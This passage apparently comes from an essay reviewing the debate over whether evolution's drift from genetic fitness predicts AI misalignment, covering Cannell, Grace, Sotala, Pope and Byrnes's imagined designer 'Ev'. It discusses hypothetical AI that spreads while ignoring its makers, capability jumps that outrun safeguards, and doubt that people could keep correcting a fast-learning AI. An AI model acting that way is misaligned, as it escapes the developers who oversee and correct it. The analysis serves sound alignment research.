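Soares also claims that human motives departed from fitness, which has drawn the opposite objection, that evolution succeeded. Byrnes reviews this dispute too. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that evolution should be judged by its result. There are about 8 billion people and at most 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber their closest relatives by more than 25,000 to one. Cannell considers some couples' use of condoms a detail of a very successful design.

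Critics replied that natural selection favours alleles that spread at the expense of their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose that carriers of an allele have 1% more children than non-carriers, but that the allele also harms the whole group, and that this harm alone would reduce everyone's number of children by 10% if all carried it. Carriers keep their 1% advantage however common the allele becomes, so it spreads to everybody, and people end up with about 9% fewer children than before. The size of a population therefore can't show whether its members are doing what selection favours.

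Defining escape by direction supports the critics. Under this definition, culture has escaped when a learned behaviour lowers its bearers' fitness compared with what they could otherwise achieve, and having small families in rich countries almost certainly does. Byrnes points out that people who really wanted to maximise their genetic fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Farming, by contrast, probably increased both the population and the share of it descended from farmers, so for most of history the departure from fitness was much smaller.

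Cannell has a better argument about what would count as failure. People who fear advanced AI mostly fear that it will destroy everything its makers care about, and humans have done nothing comparable to their genes, since there are more copies of human DNA than ever. He adds that some people consciously want many descendants, and that alleles behind this wish would spread if other motives failed. The resistance allele in the example of the costly norm would spread in the same way. But the process takes centuries at best, and it would work only if people kept reproducing through DNA throughout.

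Katja Grace (2024) makes a related case in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, calling humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense of the term. One reader objected that this supports predicting that advanced AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what people trained it to do. Another called the argument group selection under a new name. The first objection seems more damaging to me, since an AI that spread everywhere and ignored its makers would also count as a success in Grace's broad sense.

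In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) questions whether fitness was ever a target. As Byrnes summarises it, he argues that selection gave people particular drives, and that these still work. People still eat when hungry and like sweet things. This fits the biology of motives well, but it doesn't show that the drives still lead to reproduction. Sex, for example, need no longer lead to children.

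### Byrnes's imagined designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the genome to the code that sets up a learning system, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained AI. Evolution then corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings. In 2023 Pope had already rejected attempts to save the analogy by giving programmers the role of evolution, because different causes determine what programmers choose and what evolution selects.

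Byrnes therefore replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be genetically fit. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as hunger, curiosity and an aversion to pain, and she tests them in the Africa of the time. She then leaves and returns in 2025 to find people taking drugs to change the appetites she gave them, exploring video games instead of landscapes, and caring intensely about the position of Jupiter. Many of their inventions satisfy these drives more directly than anything in the test environment did, but without the benefits she meant the drives to bring.

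The story assumes that culture escaped natural selection by changing faster than genes could. Byrnes says that, to make the analogy work, he assumes the genes Ev designed stay essentially the same while she is away. This is biologically false, because 100,000 years is about 3,700 generations, and far fewer were enough for milk drinking to change human genes. But the error does little harm to his point. The ability of northern Europeans to digest milk as adults would surprise Ev less than social media. Her surprises come from recent inventions, and human genes have changed little since those appeared.

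The story also means Byrnes doesn't have to settle whether humans serve genetic fitness. If people replaced DNA with some sturdier molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. Byrnes concludes only that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too.

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Progress requires people to select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as to generate ideas and pass them on. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. They got no new data, but they could tell which ideas made sense, and they kept those. On this view, an AI that absorbs all of human culture can generate ideas and pass them on, and the sudden change would come when it could also select the good ones and keep building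 on them.

This is a better account of cumulative culture than one based only on how much information passes between generations. It agrees with Mesoudi and Thornton's definition, in which a change must improve performance before the cycle repeats. It also weakens Pope's claim that the human jump was a single release of stored-up learning, because people are still generating, selecting and accumulating changes, and have not slowed down.

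### What depends on how people train AI

Biology can't show whether AI training has an untapped reserve. Pope's evidence comes from experiments with two-level training, in which one process adjusts a system that is itself learning. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner level as on the outer, but later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning. Pope infers that developers would gain nothing from a gap between the two levels as large as evolution's. Kulveit replied that current training is obviously inefficient in another way. If you explain something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, it will have forgotten that in a new conversation, whereas a person would remember.

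Byrnes made a similar observation in early 2025. He wrote that publicly available models could not yet generate, select and accumulate ideas together to any significant degree. What a model worked out lasted for one conversation, whereas scientists delete mistakes from their textbooks and the next generation learns from the corrected version. He also noted that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. But he allowed that the next year's models might already combine all three abilities.

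Success in mathematics would in any case be a poor guide to success in other fields, because software can check a formal proof with certainty. An AI could therefore get far in mathematics without the judgement that the mathematicians in the locked building relied on. Byrnes points out that there is no comparable check for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business.

AI systems may also accumulate knowledge by helping to build their successors. Pope names two ways progress could still become very fast, which are AIs doing AI research and AIs gathering their own training data. He expects AI research by AIs to speed up progress sharply around the time when AIs contribute more than people do.

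Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble human culture, since people also work out how to teach one another and prepare better lessons for their children. Pope rates the resemblance as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He adds that even a rapid acceleration would not be a sharp left turn unless existing safeguards failed at the same time.

Researchers can partly test whether these methods would fail. Pope lists eight methods for making AI behave as its developers intend and eleven recent advances in capability, and proposes combining them at random to see whether the advances undermine the methods. He expects small problems that ordinary engineering can fix. Mowshowitz objects that such tests cover systems of similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones.

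Another difference from the human case is that developers can inspect an AI every day, retrain it or switch it off, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that this changes the situation considerably, but doubts that people could keep up with an AI that was constantly working out new things. Natural selection could not correct humans in this way, because it acted only through births and deaths, and people had usually moved on to the next invention before it could act on any particular one.
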